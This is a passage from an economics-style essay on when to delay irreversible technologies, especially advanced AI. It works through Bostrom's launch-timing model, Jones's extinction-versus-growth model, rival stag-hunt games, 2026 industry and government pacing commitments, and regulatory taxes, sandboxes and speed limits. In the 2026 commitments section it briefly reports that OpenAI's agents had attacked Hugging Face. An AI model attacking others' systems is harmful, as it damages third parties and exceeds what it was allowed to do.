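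Ord and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to humanity's largest choices. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then undertake a long reflection to work out what kind of future to aim for before committing to one. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars.

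The proposal follows fairly naturally if future people count fully and the delay is short compared with the future. It doesn't require stopping medical research, since it concerns only choices that would permanently set humanity's direction. But the information has to come from moral argument, and nobody knows how often centuries of argument would correct a serious mistake. If people only became more attached to the views they started with, h would be close to zero.

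The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible steps for so long would probably require a very powerful world government, which might itself become permanent. MacAskill acknowledges that a society may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent other things from becoming permanent. The reflection would keep more options open than it closes only if those institutions let it end.

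### Superintelligence and people now alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has more reason to want technology to develop quickly, because those people may die of old age before better technology arrives. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching such an AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

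His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine that extends this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for x up to about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, so the high limit depends mostly on the assumption about medicine.

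The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that we should launch before safety work has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months.

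Bostrom also describes a 2021 model by Binder that applies the same balance to humanity's survival. The cost of waiting is then the background risk of extinction from causes other than AI. With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, the results are:

| Risk during a year of waiting | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of death for each living person | 19% | 8 months |
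| 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.1% | 51 years |

The first row is Bostrom's result, and the others follow from Binder's condition. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put the risk from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of AI and the pace of safety work but still disagree about whether to wait eight months or 29 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

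Discounting can also favour waiting, the opposite of its effect in the stopping rule. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent of its level each year. Without discounting, it is best to launch at once, but at a discount rate of 3 per cent it is best to wait 29 years. Discounting most reduces the weight of the effects that last longest. In Bostrom's model these are the extra centuries of life, which are the reason to hurry, whereas in the running example they are the harm from adopting, which is the reason to wait. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again, even at 3 per cent.

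Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before general use. In one scenario, safety research progresses rapidly for 1.3 years and then slows sharply. The best pause ends exactly when progress slows, whether the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent. However, the pace of progress in this scenario is an assumption. If studying the finished system did not speed up safety research, there would be less reason to finish the system quickly.

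Bostrom also models learning separately from safety work. The planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is but runs tests, each of which fails with a probability equal to the current risk. Across eight scenarios, being able to test shifts the average launch date by up to two years in either direction and raises expected welfare by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent. Most of the benefit of waiting in this model therefore comes from making the system safer, though he attributes the small gains from testing partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

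Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, since many of the paper's scenarios favour reaching superintelligence sooner than we otherwise would. But the paper leaves out the interests of future generations, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, and Bostrom says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

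He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Computer hardware may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when it ends. A temporary pause may also turn into a permanent ban. Agreeing in advance on a clear condition for ending the pause would reduce the last risk but do little about the other two.

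### Economic growth and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He presented his model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and published it in a journal the following year.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. They should stop using AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk, which is ten in this example.

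How long people should use AI depends heavily on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start with either value of γ.

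Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve anyone's life only up to a limit. The benefit of living longer doesn't level off in this way, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk.

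Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. Jones's planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and they would accept less risk.

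These limits compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk, and his inputs suggest that even modest progress could justify a long wait. With γ = 2, 10 per cent growth and a halved death rate, the highest acceptable risk is 29 per cent. If the risk today is 20 per cent, using AI now is better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if safety work brings the risk below about 17 per cent by then.

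## When rivals can adopt first

The earlier calculations assumed that one planner decides whether a technology stays out of use. Companies and governments are rarely in that position. When several parties could each adopt a technology, any one of them can take away the others' option to wait by adopting it. For example, waiting ten years for safer AI is possible only if nobody else releases a dangerous version in the meantime.

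### Two parties and one technology

Suppose two countries can each permanently adopt the technology in the running example. A country that adopts gains 10 per period. If the technology is harmful, a single adopter causes 25 of harm per period in both countries, and a second adopter adds no further harm. An engineered organism that spreads across borders might behave this way. Both countries still learn for certain after the first period whether the technology is harmful.

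If one country waits and its rival adopts, the waiting country faces an expected harm of 7.5 in each period and gains nothing in the first. In the second period it may as well adopt, since any harm is already happening, and it gains 10. It ends up with 10 − 15 = −5. The four possible outcomes are:

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | Both get 7 | Country gets −5, rival gets 5 |
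| Country adopts | Country gets 5, rival gets −5 | Both get 5 |

Adopting is worth 5 to a country whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 12q on average, so waiting is better only if q is below 1/6. A country that is 80 per cent sure its rival will wait should therefore adopt, although both countries would do better if both waited.

Joint waiting is stable, because a country that adopted alone would get 5 instead of 7. Joint adoption is stable too, because a country that held back alone would get −5 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom may run off after a hare. A country that trusts its rival to wait prefers to wait too, so joint waiting fails only if the countries doubt each other.

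Each additional rival makes it less certain that everyone will wait. If ten rivals each have a 2 per cent chance of adopting, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent, which is already too high for waiting to be worthwhile. One optimistic country can also end the wait. If it puts the probability of harm at 0.2 instead of 0.3, it expects 10 from adopting and 8 from joint waiting, so it adopts even if it is sure the others would wait. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning parties decides for all of them because any one of them can act alone.

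The result is different if most of the harm stays with the adopter and only a share s of it reaches a country that hasn't adopted. If a rival is certain to adopt, waiting is worth 7 − 15s for s up to 0.6, which is more than 5 when s is below about 0.13. An education ministry is probably in this position, because language models in another country's schools have little effect on its own pupils. It can also learn from the other country's results.

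A ministry like this might even wait too long, hoping someone else will go first. In 1996, Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found signs of this among oil companies with neighbouring leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where everyone nearby learns something from the first well.

### What verification changes

Verification can reassure each country that the other is still waiting. It also limits the damage if the other stops. Suppose a country detects its rival's adoption after a share t of the first period and adopts at once. It then gets 5 − 10t instead of −5, and waiting is the better choice if q is below 1/(1 + 5t):

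| Time needed to detect and respond | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| The whole first period | 17% |
| Half of it | 29% |
| A fifth | 50% |
| A tenth | 67% |

The time a company needs to respond to a broken agreement matters as much as the time it needs to detect one. A company with a finished but unreleased model can respond quickly, so it can trust its rivals with less risk than a company that has stopped work. But such a company can also break an agreement quickly.

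Reassurance that the other side will wait is enough to make both wait in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. There, each side does better by adopting, whether or not the other waits, even though both would prefer joint waiting to joint adoption. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if adopting first brings an extra gain of more than 2, perhaps because early customers stay with the first supplier.

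It also becomes one if each adopter causes only half the harm, or 12.5 per period in both countries. Adopting alone is then worth 12.5, compared with 7 for joint waiting, and waiting alone is worth −0.5, compared with 5 for joint adoption. Inspectors could report that a country had adopted, but this would deter adoption only if it led to a penalty of more than 5.5. The other country's response may be a large enough penalty. If it also adopts immediately, the country that broke the agreement gets 5 instead of 12.5, which is less than the 7 it would have got by waiting.

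### Firms competing for the same option

Investment theorists have studied similar races between firms. Suppose two firms could enter a new market, and the first to enter earns extra profits until the second follows. Each would like to wait for the same trigger as a firm without rivals, but each also wants to enter just before the other. So both move their planned entry earlier, until going first is worth no more than going second. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of pre-emption for new technologies in 1985.

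In 2002 Steven Grenadier modelled firms that expand their capacity gradually while demand fluctuates. Firms with more competitors expand at a lower price. If a 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by 1.5 per cent, a monopolist waits to expand until the price is three times the level at which expansion would just break even in a perfectly competitive market. Two firms wait until it is 1.5 times that level, and ten firms until it is about 1.07 times.

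In Grenadier's model, firms follow investment plans that don't react to what their competitors build. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that these plans are not stable once firms can react, because any firm can invest sooner and take the growth its rivals had planned to capture later. In the stable outcome they describe, the option to delay is worth nothing.

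Firms still wait for a high price, as in Leahy's result, rather than investing as soon as prices cover their costs. With β = 2 in the earlier trigger formula, new capacity at that price would be worth twice its cost if nobody else expanded. Competitors' expansion removes half of this value, so each investment only breaks even.

If two firms both expand whenever the price reaches a fixed level, competition removes all the profit from waiting. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) shows that they can keep some of it if the price at which they expand falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that builds too much then causes its rival to expand sooner, which lowers future prices and makes the extra building unprofitable.

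With the demand in the previous example and two firms of equal size, the trigger can start as high as 1.5 times the break-even price. It falls to 1.25 times by the time both have doubled in size. If one firm starts smaller, it expands alone until it catches up, and then both grow together. The firms need no agreement or threat of a price war, but each has to see the other's capacity and be able to respond immediately.

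Competition can also make firms delay investment. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two firms that could do research towards the same patent, which only one can win. Under some conditions, one firm invests early to get ahead, and competition reduces the value of waiting. Under other conditions, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, and longer than would be best for them jointly, because each fears starting a patent race.

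Differences between firms can preserve some of the value of waiting too. Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, finds that waiting still has significant value in a competitive market with dissimilar firms, and that firms turn down some projects with a positive net present value. Firms may also not know how close their rivals are to investing. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* includes this uncertainty in a model of competing investors, where the fear of pre-emption affects how long to wait.

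So competition does not always destroy the value of waiting. But the firms in these models lose only profits if a rival adopts first. A country waiting for news about a harm may lose the benefit and also suffer the harm, which is why its payoff in the two-party example is −5 rather than 0. It therefore has more reason than these firms to stop waiting when it doubts that its rivals will wait, and more to gain from being able to see what they are doing.

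### Adopting too early without a race

Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms may adopt too early even without rivals. In this part of their model, one firm in each sector chooses when to switch to the new technology. The firm earns all of the sector's output but counts only the part of the damage that falls on itself. It applies the planner's adoption rule to this smaller damage, so it accepts the risk sooner.

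In their illustration, a firm bears the square root of the full damage, measured as a multiple of output. If the damage is one times output, the firm bears all of it. If the damage is four times output, it bears only half, and the most harmful sectors therefore have the most distorted incentives. Solving the firms' condition with the earlier inputs for AI gives the following shares of sectors using the technology:

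| Year | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

Firms and the planner start adopting at the same time, because firms in the least harmful sectors bear the full damage, but they differ most later on. With slower growth, firms adopt the technology in every sector by about year 31, around twelve years earlier than the planner would.

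Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose the damage from a social media platform would be five times its output, and the platform would bear one-fifth of it. The damage from a factory would be twice its output, and the factory would bear all of it. With slower growth, the platform adopts in about year 18 and the factory in about year 29. The planner would have the factory adopt first, in year 29, and the platform in year 43. Their *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) extends the analysis to sectors that also differ in how productive the technology is and how likely they are to be unable to stop using it.

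A pact between companies would not solve this problem. As calculated earlier, a company in the running example prefers waiting only if it pays for more than about 87 per cent of the harm. Two companies that each pay for less than that would rather adopt together than wait together, even if they trust each other completely. They might still agree to slow down for their own benefit, but the pace that suits them could be too fast for everyone else.

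### What AI companies and governments committed to in 2026

A commitment about the pace of AI can preserve an option now by keeping a system from being built or released. It can also give developers a way to wait together later, for example by letting them check on one another. Many statements in favour of caution neither hold back a system nor help developers wait together.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the two-party example, the old pledge meant waiting regardless of q, which is a mistake if q is above one-sixth. The new policy may preserve an option while Anthropic is well ahead, but not in a close race. It also gives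 competitors less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, and so less reason to hold back themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought more powerful agents of this kind could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

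Amodei's case includes both learning and safeguards. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers can learn about later systems before building them. This was less true in 2023 because, as Amodei says, models then couldn't act coherently as agents.

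He proposed three steps, and they differ in what they would do for the option to wait:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. This delays nothing, but it creates a means of verification.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such limits would preserve an option if companies kept to them.
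- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. This could preserve an option worldwide, but Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognised the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This is the most useful result so far for joint waiting, but its value depends on what the evaluators may disclose. An evaluator who can confirm that a company follows its own safety rules may not be free to warn a competitor that the company is speeding up. In the two-party example, that warning is what makes waiting less risky.

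The limits on progress are harder to arrange because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei asked for antitrust waivers. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for an exemption or new laws. Both can be right, since companies can publish their safety methods and give evaluators access without agreeing on a common pace. But the proposed limits won't preserve the option to wait until companies agree on a pace or slow down individually.

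Others who replied committed to less. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which neither preserves the option to wait nor creates a way to use it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Such a body could give its members a way to wait together, but only once it exists and has some power over them.

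Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and mechanisms to make the proposals "more than just talk". He also wanted open models to thrive alongside closed ones. Auditors would help companies wait together, but releasing a powerful model's weights would let many more people end the wait.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a more specific form of joint waiting. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers, once notified, pause related work too. If companies adopted this scheme, it would preserve an option when there was something definite to investigate. A company would also lose less by reporting a danger, because it wouldn't have to stop alone. But a company that expected to fail might be tempted to test less thoroughly, so the scheme needs evaluators who can choose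 the tests.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Laws are a better answer to a reckless rival than a pledge because they could apply to companies that would never volunteer. However, the principles are only a proposal until a legislature enacts them.

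Governments were less receptive to slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. This position does not preserve the option to wait, and it gives other countries reason to expect American companies to continue.

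The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Part of the complaint is understandable, because he also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A country that expects an agreement to keep it in second place will value joint waiting less than its rival. The United States, meanwhile, worries that China would use a slowdown to catch up.

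Later in September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither promised to delay anything, but the channel lets each ask what the other is doing, which could eventually help them coordinate a delay.

### Whether waiting alone only changes who leads

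Critics of unilateral delay argue that if a careful company stops, someone less careful will still build the technology, and the careful company will lose its influence over safety standards and the income that pays for its research. Amodei makes a similar point about countries when he writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The two-party example supports the critics if the rival will adopt anyway, because waiting alone is then the worst choice.

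However, a rival's decision may depend on what it sees the other country do. Suppose the rival in the original example chooses only after seeing that the first country is waiting and will continue to wait. The rival gets 7 if it also waits and 5 if it adopts, so it waits. So q should be the probability that the rival adopts when it sees the other country holding back, which may be much lower than the probability that it adopts in a race. This argument fails if the rival is more optimistic about the technology, bears little of the harm or gains a lot by being first.

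A leader can also wait without giving up first place. If its nearest competitor needs a year to catch up, it can use most of that year for testing and safety work. Anthropic's February policy allows for this in principle, but a lead helps safety only if the company eventually uses some of it to wait. Competitors may catch up faster than expected by copying published methods or stealing models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the leader's speed affects everyone else's. Anthropic hopes that its good practices will spread through what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race. He also argues that a company can promote good practices from second place. If so, a company that slows down would lose less influence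 than the critics assume.

The critics' case is strongest when there are many possible adopters and any one of them could cause the whole harm. Frontier AI may be closer to the two-party example for now. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the two companies could gain a good deal of time by slowing down together, though only while their combined lead lasts. Both have said they want a slower pace, but each would need evidence of what the other is training before it could safely rely on the other's statement.

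## Policy rules that keep the choice open

If a law sets the pace of adoption for every company, none of them has to trust its rivals to wait. But a regulator usually has to choose that pace, and knows less about the technology than the companies do. The rules economists have proposed differ mainly in what the regulator needs to know.

### A tax on early use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax that a firm pays each year it uses the new technology before any disaster:

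tax = µλη × (k − c) × N / (r − g₁)

As before, µλ is the chance of a disaster this year and η is the probability that the firm then cannot switch back. Yearly damage is k times the technology's yearly output, N, and the firm bears c times N of it. Dividing by r − g₁, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives the discounted sum of the damage over all later years. The tax equals the chance that a disaster happens this year and the firm cannot switch back, multiplied by what other people would lose.

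The tax preserves the option to wait by making early use expensive, but a firm can still go ahead if it gains enough to cover everyone's expected losses.

The social media platform from the earlier example does damage of five times its output and bears one-fifth of that damage. With the same inputs for AI and growth of 2.6 per cent, its tax starts at 143 per cent of its yearly output, then falls to 60 per cent after 20 quiet years and to 20 per cent after 43. The tax delays the platform's adoption from about year 18 to year 43, as the planner would want.

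The tax rate doesn't have to be exact. If the government charged half the right tax throughout, the platform would adopt about eight years too early, and if it charged double, about nine years too late. But errors in some of the inputs could make the tax wrong by far more than a factor of two. If the technology grew by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, a difference too small for anyone to forecast over many decades, the right tax would be seven times as high and would start at ten times the platform's output.

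In money terms, the tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is higher than the technology's growth rate. If a disaster would take 50 years to arrive on average, λ would be 2 per cent. If the technology grew at 2.6 per cent, the possible damage would then grow faster than its probability fell, and the tax would keep rising in the long run.

A government could instead threaten to tax the damage after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that firms would believe this threat, because by then the tax would no longer change anyone's choice of technology. Firms that could switch back would already have done so, and the rest would be unable to.

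### Holding back the most dangerous sectors

A separate tax for each sector requires detailed estimates of damage. A single rate for all sectors would be simpler, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt. In the earlier example, the factory bears damage equal to twice its output, while the platform bears damage equal to its output. The platform therefore adopts first at any common rate, although the planner wants the factory to adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate can fully correct firms' choices only if the sectors that do more damage also bear more of it themselves.

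Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a regulatory sandbox. In their model, this means that sectors with potential damage below a certain limit may use the technology freely, while the others have to wait until a set date, whereas the term usually means a supervised trial. For the platform and the factory, a limit between two and five times output and a date in year 43 would produce the right order and timing. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if every firm bears less than the full damage, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. Combining a sandbox with a single tax is better than using either alone.

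A regulator needs less information to set up a sandbox than to set separate taxes, since it only has to divide sectors into more and less dangerous ones and choose a date. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and policing more strictly than others.

The weak point of the restriction is its fixed end date. With slower growth, every firm in the model wants the technology by about year 31. If the restriction ended in year 40, all the remaining sectors would adopt on the same day, including some the planner would hold back for longer. A date set in advance also suits a model in which either a disaster happens or nothing does, but real evidence may arrive sooner or later than the regulator expected, and some may come only from use in the sectors the sandbox has closed to the technology.

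### A speed limit that changes with the news

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of a technology, and a firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything. The cap never falls, because in the model nobody can scale the technology back. How much the cap rises depends on what the regulator has learned from use and from the passage of time.

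The regulator sets the cap at the level of adoption they would choose if they controlled the technology themselves and knew only what they know now. In the version of the running example where news comes from using the technology, the cap would be 78 per cent of the economy in the first period. It would then rise to 100 per cent if no harm came to light, and otherwise stay at 78. If no news were coming, the regulator would choose full adoption immediately, so the cap would start at 100 per cent and restrict nobody.

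Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is about firms that know more than the regulator. It shows that no other rule, including taxes and fixed caps, has a better worst case for society than the speed limit. The worst case is society's lowest expected payoff across anything the firm may privately know and a wide range of preferences it may have.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit always achieves at least that much. A firm that goes as fast as the limit allows carries out exactly the regulator's own plan. It would go slower, and give up immediate gains, only because it has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since the firm has relatively more to gain and less to lose than society, any reason good enough to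 slow the firm down is also good enough for society.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. Society gains more as a good technology spreads and loses more as a bad one does.
- The firm knows everything that the regulator knows, and perhaps more.
- The firm gains when society gains and loses when society loses, but gives relatively more weight to the gains. (Formally, its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's and is zero when society's is zero.)
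- The regulator can see the technology's scale and can make exceeding the cap prohibitively expensive.

The assumption about gains and losses excludes some important firms. In the running example, a company that pays for less than 40 per cent of the harm makes money even from a harmful technology. It would always go at the speed limit, so the result for society would be only as good as the regulator's own information allowed. A company that pays for all the harm but keeps only half the benefit expects to lose 2.5 per period from a technology that society would benefit from adopting, and a speed limit can't make it go faster.

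The second theorem is about whether a regulator will later want to change the rule it announced. A firm that expects a change may adjust its behaviour to get a rule it prefers. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the guarantee in the first theorem.

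Other rules with the same cap might reward firms for scaling up towards it. The regulator would eventually do better to remove the reward, so that a firm that gets bad news could stop. The speed limit pays no such reward, so the regulator has no reason to abandon it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's tax still works exactly when the government knows how much damage each firm ignores, while the speed limit is designed for a regulator who doesn't know this. But a regulator who understands the technology poorly will set a bad cap, which makes the guarantee worth little.

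Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. Enforcing a limit on AI also requires first defining "scale," which could mean the computing power used to train a model, the number of people using it, or the tasks it performs without supervision. A limit on computing power would do little to stop schools from adopting an existing model too quickly.

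### Stages, moratoria and a way out

Staged approval keeps a decision open by dividing it into smaller ones. Before a company can produce oil in American federal waters, for example, the Department of the Interior must draw up a five-year programme of lease sales, sell the leases, review exploration plans, and then review production plans (*Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell*, D.C. Circuit, 2015). The department can refuse an exploration plan that would unduly harm aquatic life, even after selling the lease.

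Staged approval works if each stage reveals something useful for the next and the regulator can still refuse. But an early approval can make later refusals harder. The court noted that governments and companies make long-term plans around the five-year programme. By the time an exploration plan arrives, a company has paid for its lease and a local port may have expanded. A long approval process can therefore gradually make a project more likely to go ahead despite bad news, which lowers the value of waiting.

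A moratorium keeps the choice open but gives up all the technology's benefits while it lasts. It needs a research programme, or there will be no new evidence to consider at the review date. It also needs a rule for what happens if nobody reaches a decision by then. If the ban ends automatically, people who want the technology can gain by delaying the research, and if it continues automatically, their opponents can. A government can reduce both problems by funding the research at the start and saying what evidence would end the ban.

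The United States banned drilling off much of its coast from 1982 and partly lifted the bans in 2009. The following year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill. The rig was in a part of the Gulf of Mexico where drilling had continued throughout the bans, so some of the most important evidence about the danger of drilling came from outside the closed areas.

Deepwater Horizon also illustrates the risk of relying on being able to stop a technology later. The well had a device for sealing it in an emergency, but the device failed and oil flowed for 87 days. An authority that invests in the ability to withdraw a technology has to test that ability under realistic conditions and keep testing it as use of the technology grows.

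Small improvements in the ability to withdraw may not change the decision. In the running example with perfect news, adopting at once is worth 9.5 − 4.5η and waiting is worth 7. If η starts at 1, lowering it has the following value:

| η after the investment | Value of adopting now | Better choice | Most the planner should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.9 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.4 | 7.7 | Adopt | 0.7 |
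| 0.2 | 8.6 | Adopt | 1.6 |
| 0 | 9.5 | Adopt | 2.5 |

An exit that works less than about 44 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because the planner would still do better to wait. If the planner cannot wait, perhaps because others have already decided to adopt, every reduction of 0.2 in η is worth 0.9. Improving the means of withdrawal is therefore more clearly worthwhile for technologies that people will use anyway.

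### Genetically modified sugar beet in Europe

Sugar beet competes so badly with weeds that an untreated field can lose its whole crop. Monsanto and Aventis developed genetically modified beet that tolerates a weedkiller that kills most other plants. Farmers could then spray less often and with fewer chemicals. But the beet might pass its new genes to wild relatives, and nobody would be able to remove those plants from the wild.

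The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, without passing a formal ban. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity Versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, examined whether this was the right decision for sugar beet. They could not estimate the damage to biodiversity, so they calculated how large it would have to be to justify waiting. Their formula rearranges the investment trigger:

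I* = R + W / h

I* is the largest irreversible cost at which immediate release is still worthwhile. W is the reversible benefit, mainly cheaper weed control for farmers. The hurdle rate, h, is β / (β − 1). More uncertainty about W raises h, which lowers the irreversible cost that society should tolerate.

R stands for irreversible benefits, which the earlier examples left out. The older weedkillers can permanently harm farmers' health and wildlife, so a delay in replacing them may do lasting harm too. Demont and colleagues counted a benefit of €0.69 per kilogram of pesticide avoided, plus a small amount for lower carbon dioxide emissions from fewer tractor trips.

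To estimate W, they simulated the European sugar market. They assumed that farmers would adopt the new beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted a similar soybean, until the beet covered 75 per cent of the area. They based h on how much profits from sugar beet had varied between 1973 and 1995. The values of h ranged from 1.25 to 1.82 in countries well suited to the crop, such as France and Germany, and from 2.10 to 3.69 in less suitable ones, such as Greece and Finland.

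The tolerable cost ranged from €50 to €212 a year per hectare of modified beet, depending on the country. The EU average was €121 a hectare, or €103 million a year, about €1 per household. Keeping the beet out meant giving up about €169 million a year in reversible benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit test would have allowed at least that much irreversible damage, so accounting for uncertainty lowered the limit by at least 39 per cent. The published 2004 article, *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*, gives the same figures of €1 and €169 million.

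Demont and colleagues thought that an average household would probably want more than €1 a year to accept the loss of biodiversity it expected, which favours the moratorium. A later chapter on the same case, *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), gives the same range of €50 to €212 but describes the environmental cost as unlikely to exceed it, which favours release. The two seem to differ because the first compares the threshold with the damage people fear, while the second compares it with the likely damage. The calculation does not settle the most disputed question, but it shows how large the damage has to be before it matters.

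The result also depends heavily on the hurdle, h. If the average benefit is about €200 a hectare and R is left out, the tolerable irreversible damage is €160 at a hurdle of 1.25 but only €54 at a hurdle of 3.69. Demont and colleagues report that the European figure changes substantially if they measure uncertainty from EU-wide profits instead of national ones. They also acknowledge that an alternative assumption about how profits fluctuate would raise the tolerable cost.

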